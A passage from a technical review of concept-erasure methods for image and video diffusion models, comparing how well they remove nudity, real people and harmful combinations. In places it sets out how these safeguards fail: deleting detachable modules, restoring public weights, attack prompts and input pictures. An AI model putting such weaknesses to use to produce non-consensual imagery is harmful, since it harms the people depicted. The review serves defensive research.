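|---|---|---|---|
| Erased celebrities recognised | 9.87% | 6.25% | 7.50% |
| Erased objects recognised | 7.81% | 9.17% | 4.17% |
| NudeNet detections | 163 | 158 | 121 |
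| Retained celebrities recognised | 73.62% | 78.50% | 83.38% |
| Retained objects recognised | 47.87% | 50.63% | 65.00% |

SuPLoRA is better than MACE on every measure except erasing celebrities. The grouping mostly saves space, reducing the adapters from 28.5 MB to 7.11 MB. The fixed B does the most to protect the broader concepts. Other retained concepts depend more on a second safeguard, ordinary denoising training on the parts of each picture that don't show the erased concept. In a version without grouping, removing the fixed B lowered recognition of retained celebrities and objects from 72.5% to 67.8%, and also removing the denoising training lowered it to 60.5%. Even with both safeguards, more than a third of the pictures of retained objects were no longer recognisable. Tu and colleagues expect the method to work worse when the concepts on a list have little in common.

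### Switching weights off

Some methods set selected weights to zero without calculating new values. *Empty SPACE* (2026) has features of both approaches, since it repeats a closed-form edit in a way that leaves many entries of the matrix at zero.

Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024), in *ConceptPrune*, looked for weights to switch off in the feed-forward layers, which process each region of the picture separately after the attention layers. They ran the model on pairs of prompts such as "a cat in Van Gogh style" and "a cat", and scored each weight by

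importance = |weight| × size of the signal that reaches it

ConceptPrune selects a weight for removal if it ranks among the most important ones for the Van Gogh prompts and also scores higher there than for the plain prompts. For example, a weight of 0.5 that receives a signal of 4 with Van Gogh and 1 without would score 0.5 × 4 = 2 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so it would be a candidate. ConceptPrune repeats this selection for roughly the first ten of the 50 generation steps and zeroes every weight selected at any of them, about 0.12% of the model's weights.

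Removing several concepts this way is harder, because some weights matter for nearly everything. Zeroing every weight that matters for any listed concept makes picture quality collapse. *Forget-It-All* (Deng, Hui and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts how many of the listed concepts each weight responds to. If a weight responds to most of them, it probably helps to draw pictures in general, so the method keeps it. For example, with ten concepts and a threshold of one half, the method zeroes a weight selected for two concepts but keeps one selected for six.

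Forget-It-All also selects weights more carefully. It selects a weight only if the weight responds more strongly to prompts with the concept than to prompts without it. The difference must exceed the normal variation between pictures and be consistent across the generation steps. The final edit removes less than 0.3% of the weights.

Deng and colleagues erased five kinds of object from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and checked five others.

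| Method | Erased objects recognised | Other objects recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.3% | 94.3% |
| MACE | 58.5% | 78.2% |
| UCE | 5.5% | 71.9% |
| ConceptPrune | 2.7% | 52.4% |
| Forget-It-All | 2.1% | 76.7% |

Forget-It-All kept far more of the other objects than ConceptPrune, but still lost almost 18 percentage points relative to the original model. MACE's poor result is hard to reconcile with the 9.17% that Tu and colleagues measured for it on 30 objects, so the way Deng and colleagues set up MACE may explain it.

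Forget-It-All reduced NudeNet's nudity detections from 743 to 32. Detections of female genitalia fell from 18 to 0, but detections of male genitalia rose from 7 to 8. The genitalia counts are tiny, but they fit the bias that Gong and colleagues found. Deng and colleagues also report that picture quality drops when the list of concepts to remove reaches the hundreds, because the method then has to switch off more of the model.

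### Erasers that attach to a model

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, kept the eraser separate from the model. Their module, SPM, adds one term to the output of a layer:

y = W x + (rᵀx) · s

The vector r detects the concept in the input x, and the vector s is the correction that removes it. With the identity matrix from the earlier example, r = (1, 0) and s = (−1, 0) would send (1, 0) to zero and leave (0, 1) alone, but they would also turn (0.6, 0.8) into (0, 0.8). UCE protected (0.6, 0.8) but altered (0, 1). No single matrix can erase (1, 0) and protect both (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), because (0.6, 0.8) is a mixture of (1, 0) and (0, 1).

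SPM avoids this by setting the strength of its correction according to the whole prompt. It measures the similarity between the CLIP encodings of the prompt and the erased concept, and the share of the concept's tokens that appear in the prompt, then uses the higher number. It therefore applies almost no correction to an unrelated prompt. For a long description of a night sky "in the style of Van Gogh", the CLIP similarity is only 0.46, but SPM applies the correction at full strength because the prompt contains the full name.

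Each module adds about 0.05% to the size of the model. Someone can train a module on Stable Diffusion and attach it to other versions of the model without further training. They can also attach several modules at once. Lyu and colleagues see this as a way to keep up with changing rules and the many altered versions of open-weight models.

Later tests suggest that SPM only partly removes concepts. In the joint test by Tu and colleagues, erased objects were still recognisable in 65% of the pictures, and NudeNet made 639 detections for SPM and 158 for MACE.

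### What someone with the weights can undo

SPM, UnHype and CARE leave the original weights intact. As with a filter, anyone who runs the model on their own computer can delete the added module, or the code that calls it, and get the unedited model back without any training. UnHype has the best celebrity scores above, but it would offer little protection for a model that anyone can download.

A developer could make SPM permanent by adding the product s·rᵀ to W, but would then lose the per-prompt adjustment that protects other concepts. UnHype can't be made permanent this way because its adapter is different for every prompt.

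UCE, RECE, MACE, SuPLoRA, ConceptPrune and Forget-It-All change the weights file itself, so there is nothing to detach, and the old values are no longer in the file. However, anyone with a copy of the original model can use that instead or copy the old values back. The original weights are already public for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, the models used for almost all of these results. A permanent edit therefore protects only a model whose unedited version has never been released.

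Even then, a user may not need to restore anything. Attacks that changed only the prompt still produced nudity about 65% of the time on models edited with RECE.

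## What changes when the model makes video?

Erasure methods made for images transfer poorly to video, even when the video model contains the layers they edit. Wan 2.1 takes in text through separate cross-attention layers, as Stable Diffusion does, so *FADE* applied four image methods to it directly. An image classifier scored every frame for nine kinds of erased object, averaging 77.8% for the unedited model, 71.6% after UCE, 66.4% after ESD-x, 63.5% after ESD-u and 54.0% after MACE. The edits also damaged unrelated videos, raising Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), the video counterpart of FID, by 23% to 72%. Versions tuned for video might do better.

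Video also adds problems that still images don't have. A clip contains dozens of frames, and a removed concept can be absent from most of them but still appear in a few. Some unwanted concepts are movements, such as a kick, which a single frame may not show. Many video generators also accept a picture as input, so a person can appear in a clip without being named in the prompt.

### Fine-tuning a video model

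In *T2VUnlearning*, Ye, Cheng and colleagues (2025) adapted ESD to two families of open-weight video models, CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo. These models predict velocities, so the training target uses ESD's formula with velocities in place of noise, as in Fan and colleagues' EraseAnything++. The substitution is exact because a velocity estimate is a rescaled noise estimate plus a fixed multiple of the noisy video, and that multiple cancels when the formula subtracts one estimate from another.

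The harder problem was the prompts. Video models usually work from long prompts, because a language model expands whatever the user typed. After an edit trained only on "beagle dog", a model could still produce a beagle running on a grassy lawn. Ye and colleagues therefore had a language model write detailed prompts for training. As in Pham and colleagues' image tests, varied prompts can also erase the surroundings, here the lawn, so Ye and colleagues added two terms to the loss:

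α · (1/N) · Σₗ ‖oₗ ⊙ (1 − M)‖² + β · ‖v(zₜ, p) − v₀(zₜ, p)‖²

The edit inserts a small adapter after each of the N attention layers, and oₗ is what the adapter adds after layer l. The mask M is 1 in the regions of the video that attend strongly to the concept's name and 0 elsewhere, so the left-hand term penalises changes outside those regions. The right-hand term keeps the edited model's velocity estimate v close to the frozen model's estimate v₀ for one related concept p, such as "person" when the erased concept is nudity.

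The table shows what each part contributed on HunyuanVideo. The object score measures whether the model can still draw ordinary things.

| Version | Frames with nudity | Object score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.08% | 88.57 |
| T2VUnlearning | 12.73% | 87.00 |
| Without detailed training prompts | 50.69% | 86.23 |
| Without the mask term | 0.45% | 81.84 |
| Without the related concept | 8.37% | 68.37 |

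Detailed prompts had the largest effect on erasure. Both protective terms caused some nudity to return, and the mask term accounts for most of the nudity that remained. On CogVideoX, the share of frames with nudity also fell, from 57.10% to 19.73% in the smaller version and from 61.80% to 16.47% in the larger one.

Ye and colleagues also erased five public figures, one at a time. They used a face recognition network to score the generated faces against real ones, with a higher score meaning a closer likeness.

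| Model | Before erasure | Erased person | The other four people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B | 0.258 | 0.091 | 0.189 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 0.385 | 0.116 | 0.254 |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.414 | 0.174 | 0.380 |

On CogVideoX, erasing one face clearly damaged the others. On HunyuanVideo, the other faces held up much better, but erasure was less reliable. Joe Biden's score, for example, fell only from 0.399 to 0.299.

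### Steering each video instead

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VideoEraser*, left the weights alone and changed how each video is made. Their program drops one token at a time from the prompt and measures how far the remaining prompt moves from the unwanted concept. If dropping a token moves the prompt far enough, the program removes the concept's direction from that token's vector. It then changes the guidance at each step:

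guided estimate = ε̂(∅) + s · ( [ε̂(p) − ε̂(∅)] − μ · [ε̂(e) − ε̂(∅)] )

Here p is the adjusted prompt and e is the unwanted concept. The strength μ grows during generation so that the early steps can settle the composition. The program averages μ over all the frames to keep them consistent.

Most of the tests used AnimateDiff, which adds a motion module to an image generator. Recognition of five celebrities, erased one at a time, fell from 59.6% to 5.0%, while recognition of other celebrities fell from 63.3% to 48.3%. The score GPT-4o gave for pornographic content fell from 90.0% to 29.4%. Generation took 1.4 times as long unless the program ran the extra estimates in parallel. As with other kinds of steering, anyone who runs the model can skip these estimates.

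Later comparisons differ on whether VideoEraser or T2VUnlearning works better. *FADE* tested both on Wan 2.1, while *CleanVideo* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used CogVideoX-2B. Their figures measure how much of the erased objects remained.

| Test | Unedited | VideoEraser | T2VUnlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1, many concepts erased together | 77.8% | 15.5% | 65.7% |
| CogVideoX-2B, one object at a time | 83.8% | 9.0% | 4.4% |
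| CogVideoX-2B, five objects together | 81.5% | 62.4% | 32.1% |

The number of concepts can't fully explain the disagreement, because T2VUnlearning also did better when Liao and colleagues erased five objects together. The choice of model may matter more, since Ye and colleagues designed T2VUnlearning for models without separate cross-attention. Both comparisons come from researchers presenting a competing method, and they may have tuned the older methods less carefully.

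### When a concept comes back partway through a clip

An average over frames can hide a brief reappearance. Suppose a parachute is absent from 78 frames of an 81-frame clip, and a classifier gives it a score of 0.9 in the other three. The average score is only 0.033, but a viewer may well notice the parachute. *FADE* therefore also measures

reactivation gap = highest frame score − average frame score

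which is 0.867 for this clip. The gap needs to be read alongside the average, because a clip that shows the parachute equally clearly in every frame has a gap of zero.

FADE's method starts with a UCE-style edit that solves for new key and value matrices, covering all the erased concepts at once. It makes two changes for video. The first is to average the vector for "parachute" with the vectors for four paraphrases that describe motion, such as "parachute drifting", because these can lie some way from the bare word. The other is to vary the strength of the edit over the denoising steps:

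W = (1 − α) · W_old + α · W_new

The strength of the edit, α, stays at 1 until the timestep has fallen to 40% of its starting value, then drops smoothly to 0.2. Keeping α at 1 throughout over-sharpened the video's texture, which forms in the later steps.

This edit takes about a minute but leaves the erased concepts largely visible. FADE therefore trains a LoRA adapter for each concept, which takes about four hours. Part of the adapter's correction is constant, and part depends on the frame and the denoising step. Each training clip has five compressed frames, equivalent to 17 ordinary ones, and training uses ESD's target with an extra penalty on the three worst. In pilot runs, penalising the average let clean frames offset a bad one, while penalising only the worst frame made training unstable. During generation, a router compares the prompt's words with each concept's name and switches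 on the adapters that match.

The researchers erased ten kinds of object, five painters' styles and nudity from one copy of Wan 2.1. They then removed parts of the method to see what each contributed to erasing objects.

| Version | Average score | Reactivation gap | FVD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FADE | 4.9% | 2.7 | 158.8 |
| Same correction in every frame | 4.2% | 8.5 | 182.6 |
| No edit to keys and values | 17.1% | 8.2 | 225.0 |
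| One adapter for all 16 concepts | 1.8% | 0.9 | 729.1 |

Using the same correction in every frame slightly improved the average but tripled the gap. The average and the gap add up to the average peak, which was 12.7% with the uniform correction and 7.6% with FADE. The single shared adapter had the smallest gap, but only because it ruined the model's videos in general.

This is good evidence that the frame-dependent correction reduces reappearance within FADE. The evidence that erased concepts also reappear with other methods is much weaker, because the paper measures the gap only for versions of FADE. For the other methods it shows example clips, including one in which a springer spaniel returns after VideoEraser had suppressed it. The paper also doesn't report the gap for the unedited model, so some of the variation between frames may be unrelated to erasure.

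FADE also reduced the share of frames with nudity from 84% to 19%, compared with 42% for VideoEraser. Prompts designed to get past safeguards still produced nudity between 7% and 32% of the time, depending on the attack. In a separate test, erasing 30 celebrities together reduced recognition of them from 88.6% to 6.4%, while recognition of ten others fell only from 90.8% to 86.1%. At four hours per adapter, training all 30 would take one graphics card about five days.

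FADE offers little protection once its files are public. The blend at each step needs the old matrices as well as the new ones, so the original weights have to come with the model. Someone could undo the removal without any training by setting α to zero and switching off the adapters.

### Checking each region before changing it

CleanVideo, Liao and colleagues' method, also varies its correction across frames and steps, but bases it on what is taking shape in each region of the video. It adds small modules to a frozen model. Each module changes a region's representation h as follows:

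h′ = h + Rᵀ (g ⊙ (A h + b − R h))

The matrix R picks out a few directions related to the concept, between 4 and 12 depending on the model. The term A h + b gives the values that h should have in those directions, and the gate g sets how far to move towards them. If the current value is 3, the desired value is 1 and the gate is 0.5, the new value is 2. Each gate is the product of three numbers between 0 and 1, which depend on the region's content, the denoising step and the prompt, so a low value for any of them keeps the change small.

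Training pairs each unwanted prompt with a harmless version of the same scene, and the wording of the harmless version strongly affects the result. When the unwanted prompt was a man using a chainsaw in a forest, training towards "a man in the forest" left chainsaws in 6.8% of frames. Training towards a man with an axe left them in 19.1%, and training towards a forest "without chainsaw" left them in 28.3%, perhaps because that prompt still contains the word.

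Liao and colleagues also used a stricter test, in which a clip fails if the erased object appears in any sampled frame.

| Model | Unedited | VideoEraser | T2VUnlearning | CleanVideo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B | 73% | 59% | 31% | 10% |
| CogVideoX-5B | 82% | 71% | 28% | 17% |
| HunyuanVideo | 76% | 62% | 36% | 8% |

A clip can fail this test because the object came back briefly or because it never left. Comparing these figures with the frame averages would help to separate the two cases, but the figures aren't comparable. The unedited CogVideoX-2B scored 83.8% on the frame average and only 73% here, which would be impossible if both measures used the same videos and criterion. The clips were also only 17 frames long, compared with FADE's 81, so a concept had less time to return.

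A clip likewise failed the nudity test if any frame showed nudity. On HunyuanVideo, a set of attack prompts produced nudity in 61.6% of clips from the unedited model, 37.3% after T2VUnlearning, 34.7% with VideoEraser and 7.9% with CleanVideo. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't apply to someone who can remove the modules.

CleanVideo also reduced visible blood from 84% of clips to 14%. The paper deliberately leaves out violent actions, because the method needs a clear harmless counterpart for whatever it removes, and that is harder to define for an action.

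### Removing a movement

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models*, looked for the parts of Wan 2.1 responsible for movements such as kicking and pushing. They scored each video with X-CLIP, a version of CLIP for video, and measured how much the score for the named movement fell after they changed the model.

They first set the verb's text vectors to zero in the cross-attention of all 30 blocks, leaving the rest of the prompt intact. This weakened some movements much more than others. The score fell by 1.53 for pushing, 1.07 for biting, 0.72 for kicking, 0.56 for headbutting and 0.42 for slapping, but rose by 0.10 for punching. The verb's text signal therefore couldn't account for all the movement, so they turned to the model's temporal position encoding.

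Self-attention doesn't account for the order of tokens by itself, so Wan 2.1 encodes position by rotating each video token's query and key through angles that depend partly on the frame. Liu and Zhang shrank the frame angles to zero, which gave every frame the same position in time. The videos became almost still, and even the camera stopped moving. This part of the model supports movement in general, so changing it can't remove kicking without also affecting walking.

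They therefore went back to cross-attention and trained it with ESD to remove six movements. The training loss fell by about 97%, but the average motion score fell by only 0.23, and three of the six movements scored higher than before. They suggest that guidance amplifies whatever is left of the movement. But the drop in loss means that the model came close to ESD's target on its training examples, so the remaining movement probably comes from prompts or half-finished videos that the training didn't cover.

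Their own method, MUTE, changes the model's output and leaves its weights alone. At each step the model makes one estimate with the full prompt c and another with a version c̃, in which the average vector of the prompt replaces the verb's. The program then calculates

d = v(c) − v(c̃),  new estimate = v(c) − α · M ⊙ d

where M is the size of d in each region divided by its largest value anywhere. In a video of someone kicking a door, d is large around the body and the point of contact, so the background changes little. Liu and Zhang set α to 5, because other words in the prompt can also carry some of the movement. The extra estimate makes generation about 47% slower.

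One test covered 20 forceful actions on Wan 2.1, with up to three prompts each. MUTE lowered the motion score by 1.24 on average, compared with 1.09 for VideoEraser, 0.50 for T2VUnlearning, 0.33 for ESD and 0.09 for UCE. It lowered the score more than VideoEraser did on 14 of the 20 actions. On CogVideoX, MUTE lowered the average score only from 0.90 to 0.61, and the score rose for six actions, including shooting.

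The motion score is unreliable. MUTE lowered it by 3.81 for punching in the main comparison but raised it by 0.08 in a smaller one. In a test on five actions, the real correction lowered the score by 1.84 and a random correction of the same size lowered it by 1.19, so much of the measured effect could come from disturbing the video in any way. A study with 17 volunteers is more convincing. They judged that MUTE suppressed the action better in 57.9% of comparisons and VideoEraser in 12.1%, and saw little difference in the rest.

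MUTE does nothing if the prompt doesn't contain the listed verb. Liu and Zhang didn't test sexual movements, which matter for NCII because a clip can sexualise a clothed person through movement alone. An edit that removes nudity may leave the model able to make such clips.

### People who enter through a picture

All of these methods depend on text to some extent. *FADE* points out that in the text-to-video version of Wan 2.1, the prompt affects the video only through the keys and values in cross-attention. An image-to-video system typically encodes the input picture and gives it to the denoiser along with the noise, so a face in the picture reaches the other layers without passing through those keys and values. Changing how the model responds to a person's name would then have little effect on the face.

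The more selective methods have the same weakness. FADE's router uses only the prompt, and CleanVideo multiplies its gate by a number that depends on the prompt. If that number is 0.05, the gate can't exceed 0.05, whatever the input picture shows. Xie and colleagues' CLEAR works inside the text encoder, which the picture may never pass through. T2VUnlearning's adapters act on the video itself and could in principle affect the picture, but Ye and colleagues trained them only with text prompts.

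Erasing nudity may hold up better than erasing a person, because users usually still request nudity in words. But an already explicit picture could supply both the person and the nudity. None of these studies tested an image-to-video model, so the size of the gap is unknown. Liu and Zhang mention ConceptGuard, a safeguard around the model that detects risky combinations of text and image but does not erase concepts from the model.

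| Method | Explicit content | Real people | Objects | Movements | Input pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2VUnlearning | Yes | Five, one at a time | Yes | No | No |
| VideoEraser | Yes | Five, one at a time | Yes | No | No |
| FADE | Yes | 30 together | Yes | No | No |
| CleanVideo | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| MUTE | No | No | Two examples, each with a movement | 20 | No |

All five studies tested concepts other than objects, but some of the most relevant results come from objects alone. These include FADE's reactivation gaps, its tests of the four image methods and its results on HunyuanVideo 1.5. FADE also erased nudity and the 30 celebrities, but from separate copies of Wan 2.1. None of the studies tested whether a model would still show a named person in an explicit scene.

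## Can a model lose a combination and keep its parts?

Researchers have removed some combinations from image models, such as a cat drawn in a sketch style, while mostly preserving the models' ability to depict each part separately. No published study appears to have edited a model's weights so that it can still depict real people and explicit content separately, but not together. Research on other combinations suggests how such an edit might work, and why it would be harder with real people.

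### The combination erasing problem

*Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Nie, Yao and colleagues, 2025) defines the problem in terms of themes. A combination, written m = c₁ ∧ c₂ ∧ … ∧ cₖ, joins several concepts in one picture. A theme is what the picture as a whole is about, such as underage drinking, and many combinations can express the same theme. The task is to change the weights so that the model becomes much less likely to produce pictures on a chosen theme but stays nearly as good at every other theme, including children alone and wine alone.

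Erasing "kids drink wine" is not enough, because "boys drink beer" expresses the same theme. Training against pictures of children drinking wine also tends to damage the model's ability to draw either children or wine, because every such picture shows both.

### How CoGFD separates a pair

Nie and colleagues' method, CoGFD, starts by having GPT-4 list the ways to express a theme. One copy of GPT-4 takes a phrase such as "kids drink wine" and writes equivalent phrases, narrower ones such as "minor imbibes wine", and the separate parts "kid", "drink" and "wine". Another copy checks the list. In one case it narrowed "youth drinks beverage", which could mean lemonade, to alcoholic drinks. The program then picks one of the new phrases and repeats the process. The resulting graph determines which phrases the training program erases and which parts it protects.

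The training that follows compares the edited model with a frozen copy of the original. For any prompt p, the difference between them is

D(p) = Σₜ ‖ε̂(zₜ, t, p) − ε̂₀(zₜ, t, p)‖

where the sum covers only the early denoising steps. For a combination m with parts c₁ to cₖ, training minimises

α · exp(−D(m)) + (1 − α) · exp(D(c₁) + … + D(cₖ))

The left-hand term shrinks as the model's response to the joint prompt moves away from the original, and the right-hand term grows as its response to any part changes. Nie and colleagues set α to 0.1 and train only the cross-attention layers.

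Before training, every D is zero and the loss is 0.1 + 0.9 = 1. Suppose an edit raises D(m) to 2, which cuts the left-hand term to 0.014. If the parts have changed by 0.05 in total, the right-hand term is 0.946 and the loss is 0.960, an improvement. If they have changed by 0.2, the right-hand term is 1.099 and the loss is 1.113, which is worse than no edit. The left-hand term can fall by at most 0.1, so a total change of more than about 0.105 in the parts raises the loss above 1, however far the combination has moved.

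The fading reward for moving away also makes CoGFD less likely to become unstable than plain gradient ascent, which turned pictures into noise in Kumari and colleagues' experiments. But as with gradient ascent, the loss doesn't specify what to draw instead, so a prompt for a child drinking wine could produce a child with juice, a glass of wine with no child, or something unrelated.

### Why the early steps matter

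As a picture forms, the noise level falls from 1,000 to zero. The early steps settle the picture's composition, including whether a child and a wine glass end up in the same scene. Nie and colleagues checked this by training on different parts of the denoising process, using combinations from UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of 20 kinds of object in 50 painting styles. They report CLIP scores, which should be low for the combination and high for its parts.

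| Noise levels used in training | Combination | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 33.13 | 31.40 |
| 0–250 (final steps) | 30.97 | 30.24 |
| 250–500 | 31.05 | 30.09 |
| 500–750 | 29.57 | 29.90 |
| 750–1,000 (early steps) | 22.38 | 29.75 |
| 990–1,000 | 23.09 | 30.05 |

Training on the early steps removed far more of the combination and barely increased the harm to the parts. Training on only the noisiest 1% of noise levels had almost the full effect.

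The list of parts was just as important. When the researchers left it out, the combination's score fell a little further, to 20.77, but the parts' score fell to 25.02.

### What CoGFD removed and what it kept

Nie and colleagues collected 100 combinations for each of ten harmful themes. They trained on one combination per theme and tested on the other 99, generating five pictures for each. On all ten themes, human reviewers found fewer inappropriate pictures after CoGFD than after any of five older methods. But the older methods were trained on a single phrase, while CoGFD also had GPT-4's list, so the result doesn't show how much the loss itself contributed.

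Five of the themes involve minors drinking, smoking, driving, working or handling weapons. The others are drunk driving, weapons in schools, smoking during pregnancy, and Muslims with pork or with alcohol. Each theme combines broad categories, so none pairs a named person with explicit content.

Another test measured how much erasing a combination damaged its parts. The researchers erased 100 pairs of an object and a painting style, one at a time. They trained each model until a classifier found neither the object nor the style in its output for the erased prompt. They then prompted the models for other pairs, some of which shared the erased object or style.

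| Method | Object recognised, when the pair shares the erased object | Style recognised, when the pair shares the erased style |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| CoGFD | 93.7% | 92.2% |
| SalUn | 91.6% | 42.8% |
| UCE | 87.3% | 73.1% |
| Concept Ablation | 80.9% | 71.8% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 69.4% | 89.7% |
| ESD | 47.5% | 41.1% |

SalUn removed the pair mostly by losing the style. Forget-Me-Not, which trains a model to reduce its attention to a concept, lost more of the object. CoGFD kept both, but it beat SalUn on objects by only about two percentage points.

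The stopping rule was stricter than the problem requires. After an edit to remove "cat in sketch style", it counted an ordinary photograph of a cat as a failure, even though that would be a good response. The rule may have pushed ESD and the other methods further than necessary, and so exaggerated the damage they did.

### A less favourable test

CoGFD did much less well when Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested it independently in *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*. They study Multi-Concept Compositional Unsafety, their term for cases where each concept is acceptable alone but a picture combining them is harmful. For example, a syringe and white powder together suggest drug use. Their benchmark, TwoHamsters, contains 51 such pairs and about 20,000 prompts.

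A model can appear safe on such a benchmark because it fails to draw both concepts. Stable Diffusion 1.4 avoided the harmful result for 58.54% of prompts, but it drew both concepts for only 48.59%. It avoided harm in 14.67% of the pictures that contained both. FLUX.1 drew both concepts 99.35% of the time, and 99.07% of those pictures were harmful. Better instruction-following therefore makes this problem worse.

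Zhang and colleagues applied several erasure methods to SDXL for the ten pairs with the most prompts. KSCU is another such method.

| Version | Harm avoided | Harm avoided when both concepts appear | Single concepts still drawn | Other pairs in the benchmark still drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.75% | 6.22% | 95.93% | 88.52% |
| CoGFD | 37.57% | 11.78% | 95.44% | 74.48% |
| UCE | 38.60% | 10.76% | 93.07% | 70.17% |
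| ESD | 39.87% | 14.89% | 93.31% | 71.85% |
| KSCU | 44.62% | 13.13% | 91.32% | 71.41% |

CoGFD kept the single concepts almost intact, as designed, but 62% of the prompts still produced the harmful combination. ESD, which wasn't designed for combinations, blocked the combination slightly more often. The researchers used default settings throughout and note that most of these methods were developed for Stable Diffusion 1.4, so careful tuning might help.

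The drop in the last column is harder to explain. CoGFD barely affected ordinary safe pairs: the model drew them 89.62% of the time, compared with 89.80% before the edit. The edit may have spread to scenes that resemble the erased ones. But adding a system prompt, which changes no weights, also lowered the last column's figure, to 78.22%.

TwoHamsters doesn't test explicit images of real people either. By definition, each of its concepts must comply with platform policies when it appears alone, and explicit content often doesn't.

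### Harm as a relation

A picture can contain both parts of a harmful combination and still be harmless. A photograph of a politician beside a nude statue shows a real person and nudity, but it isn't an intimate image of the politician. An edit that only stops two concepts from appearing together would also stop the model from generating a picture like this.

*TIDIER*, by Kaippilly Mana, Pawar and colleagues (2026), represents the harm in hateful images as a relation between a subject, an action and an object. The researchers wrote seven such patterns by hand and extracted 24 more from collections of hateful text. When a prompt matches a pattern, the program rewrites the whole relation but keeps the person's identity. For example, a prompt for a Muslim near explosives becomes one for a Muslim walking through an airport.

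Replacing only the subject in 430 prompts of this kind left 76% of the harmful relations in place, replacing only the object left 41%, and rewriting the whole relation left 8%. A language model that rewrote prompts freely left 6%, but on harmless prompts that mentioned an identity, it kept that identity only 18% of the time, compared with 89% for the combination of word and pattern matching.

TIDIER can also check the picture during generation and, if necessary, go back and redo some of the steps. Harmful and harmless pictures could be reliably told apart only near the end, so it checks at step 46 of 50 and returns to step 18. This is compatible with CoGFD's focus on early steps, because the composition is probably set long before the picture is clear enough for a program to judge.

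TIDIER doesn't change the model's weights, so it steers the model rather than erasing concepts from it. Its success depends on its list of indicator words and patterns, and deleting half of them lowered its accuracy on implicit harm from 0.81 to 0.58.

*Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (Dai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses "compositional" in a different sense, to mean removing one concept from a prompt that names several. Its method, HGSS, changes the encoded prompt during generation and also leaves the model's weights unchanged. It uses WordNet, a database of how words are related, to determine that a poodle is a mammal and a baseball bat is not. On a benchmark of erasure side effects, this cut the average rate at which erased concepts returned through narrower terms from 29.54 to 10.02.

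HGSS also tries to stop attributes from moving between objects. With an earlier method, removing the car from "a blue car next to a dog" could produce a blue dog. Similarly, if an edit removed a named person from an explicit prompt but left the explicit content, the model might attach that content to somebody else in the scene.

### The missing test on people

Existing studies provide most of the tools for a test on people. Wójcik and colleagues tested UnHype with one detector for nudity and another for celebrities, but they ran the tests separately and never asked for an explicit picture of a celebrity. The HiRM paper combined an edit for celebrities with an edit for nudity, but the aim was to remove both parts.

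The closest experiment, by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) in *Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship*, leaves the generator unchanged. It uses textual inversion, which personalises a model by learning a vector for a new word from a few photographs. They trained the vector to produce the photographed person or object in ordinary prompts, but an unrelated picture, such as a red teapot, when the prompt also contains a forbidden word, such as "naked".

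The tests covered four cases, including sexual content about a specific person. Human reviewers judged that the protected vectors blocked the unwanted combination in 99% to 100% of pictures, compared with 2% to 23% for ordinary vectors. Prompts without forbidden words still worked, with a slight loss of likeness. So a combination can be blocked while both parts remain, at least when whoever creates the likeness also builds in the restriction.

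That condition severely limits the approach. Wu and colleagues assume that a malicious user can't create a new vector, but anyone with a few photographs of the person can. Each vector also has room for only a few forbidden words, and the longest list they tested had three. A later version of the work, *THEMIS*, extends the tests to a second image model. The approach could suit a performer who wants to publish a likeness for clothed scenes only, but it offers little protection to a person whose likeness someone else creates.

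Ethical concerns probably explain much of the gap. A direct test would produce the images that the edit is meant to prevent, and producing them without the subject's consent might be a crime in places such as Arkansas. In *Unlearning at the Starting Line* (2026), a study of removing nudity, five people reviewed 2,000 generated images per method. The study had ethics approval and used no reference images or identities of real people.

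### What such a test would need

Researchers could run the test with consenting adults. They could also invent a face, train an adapter on it and treat it as a real person, although a model might handle an invented face differently from one it saw many times in training. To avoid producing explicit images, they could test the mechanism on a harmless combination, such as a named actor in a police uniform.

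The test should use people who were not used to train the edit, because success might otherwise mean only that the edit had memorised the people it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues saw this problem when they trained detectors to recognise harmful combinations. One detector found 90.56% of them when the same pairs appeared in training and testing, but only 68.26% when the test pairs were new.

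Users can probably also add some likenesses after the edit, through an adapter or an input picture. *Do Concept Replacement Techniques Really Erase Unacceptable Concepts?* (2025) found that edited models could still reproduce a supposedly erased concept when given a picture of it. Users can create combinations this way too. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-image-2, an OpenAI image generator, to merge two harmless pictures, it produced a harmful combination in about 67% of cases.

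The test would have to check each part separately, with prompts for clothed pictures of the person and for explicit pictures of invented adults. It would also have to count how often the person is recognisable in pictures from the joint prompts. Suppose 100 joint prompts produce five explicit pictures of the right person. If she is recognisable in 80 of the 100 pictures, the edit has largely separated her from the explicit content. If she is recognisable in only six, the edit has mostly damaged her face, and five of those six pictures are still explicit.

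Lu and colleagues trained MACE mostly on later steps because early changes to one person's portrait can affect other people's. This would be a problem for CoGFD, which trains on those early steps. It also measures damage to the parts only at those steps, so it could spoil the finer details of a face without increasing the loss.

### Removing the pairing or removing one part

Removing only the pairing would preserve the largest number of legitimate uses, and it matches what the European Union's new rules prohibit. However, it may unavoidably damage the parts it is meant to keep. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) proves that the overlap between an erased concept and its neighbours sets a minimum on how much any robust erasure must damage those neighbours. An explicit picture of a person overlaps with every other picture of that person and with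 every other explicit picture, and the edit is supposed to keep both the person and explicit content. Wang and colleagues studied single concepts such as horses and donkeys, so their result suggests a problem for pairings but doesn't measure it.

Developers who filter training data face a similar choice. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) argues that they can prevent a combination only by filtering out at least one of its parts.

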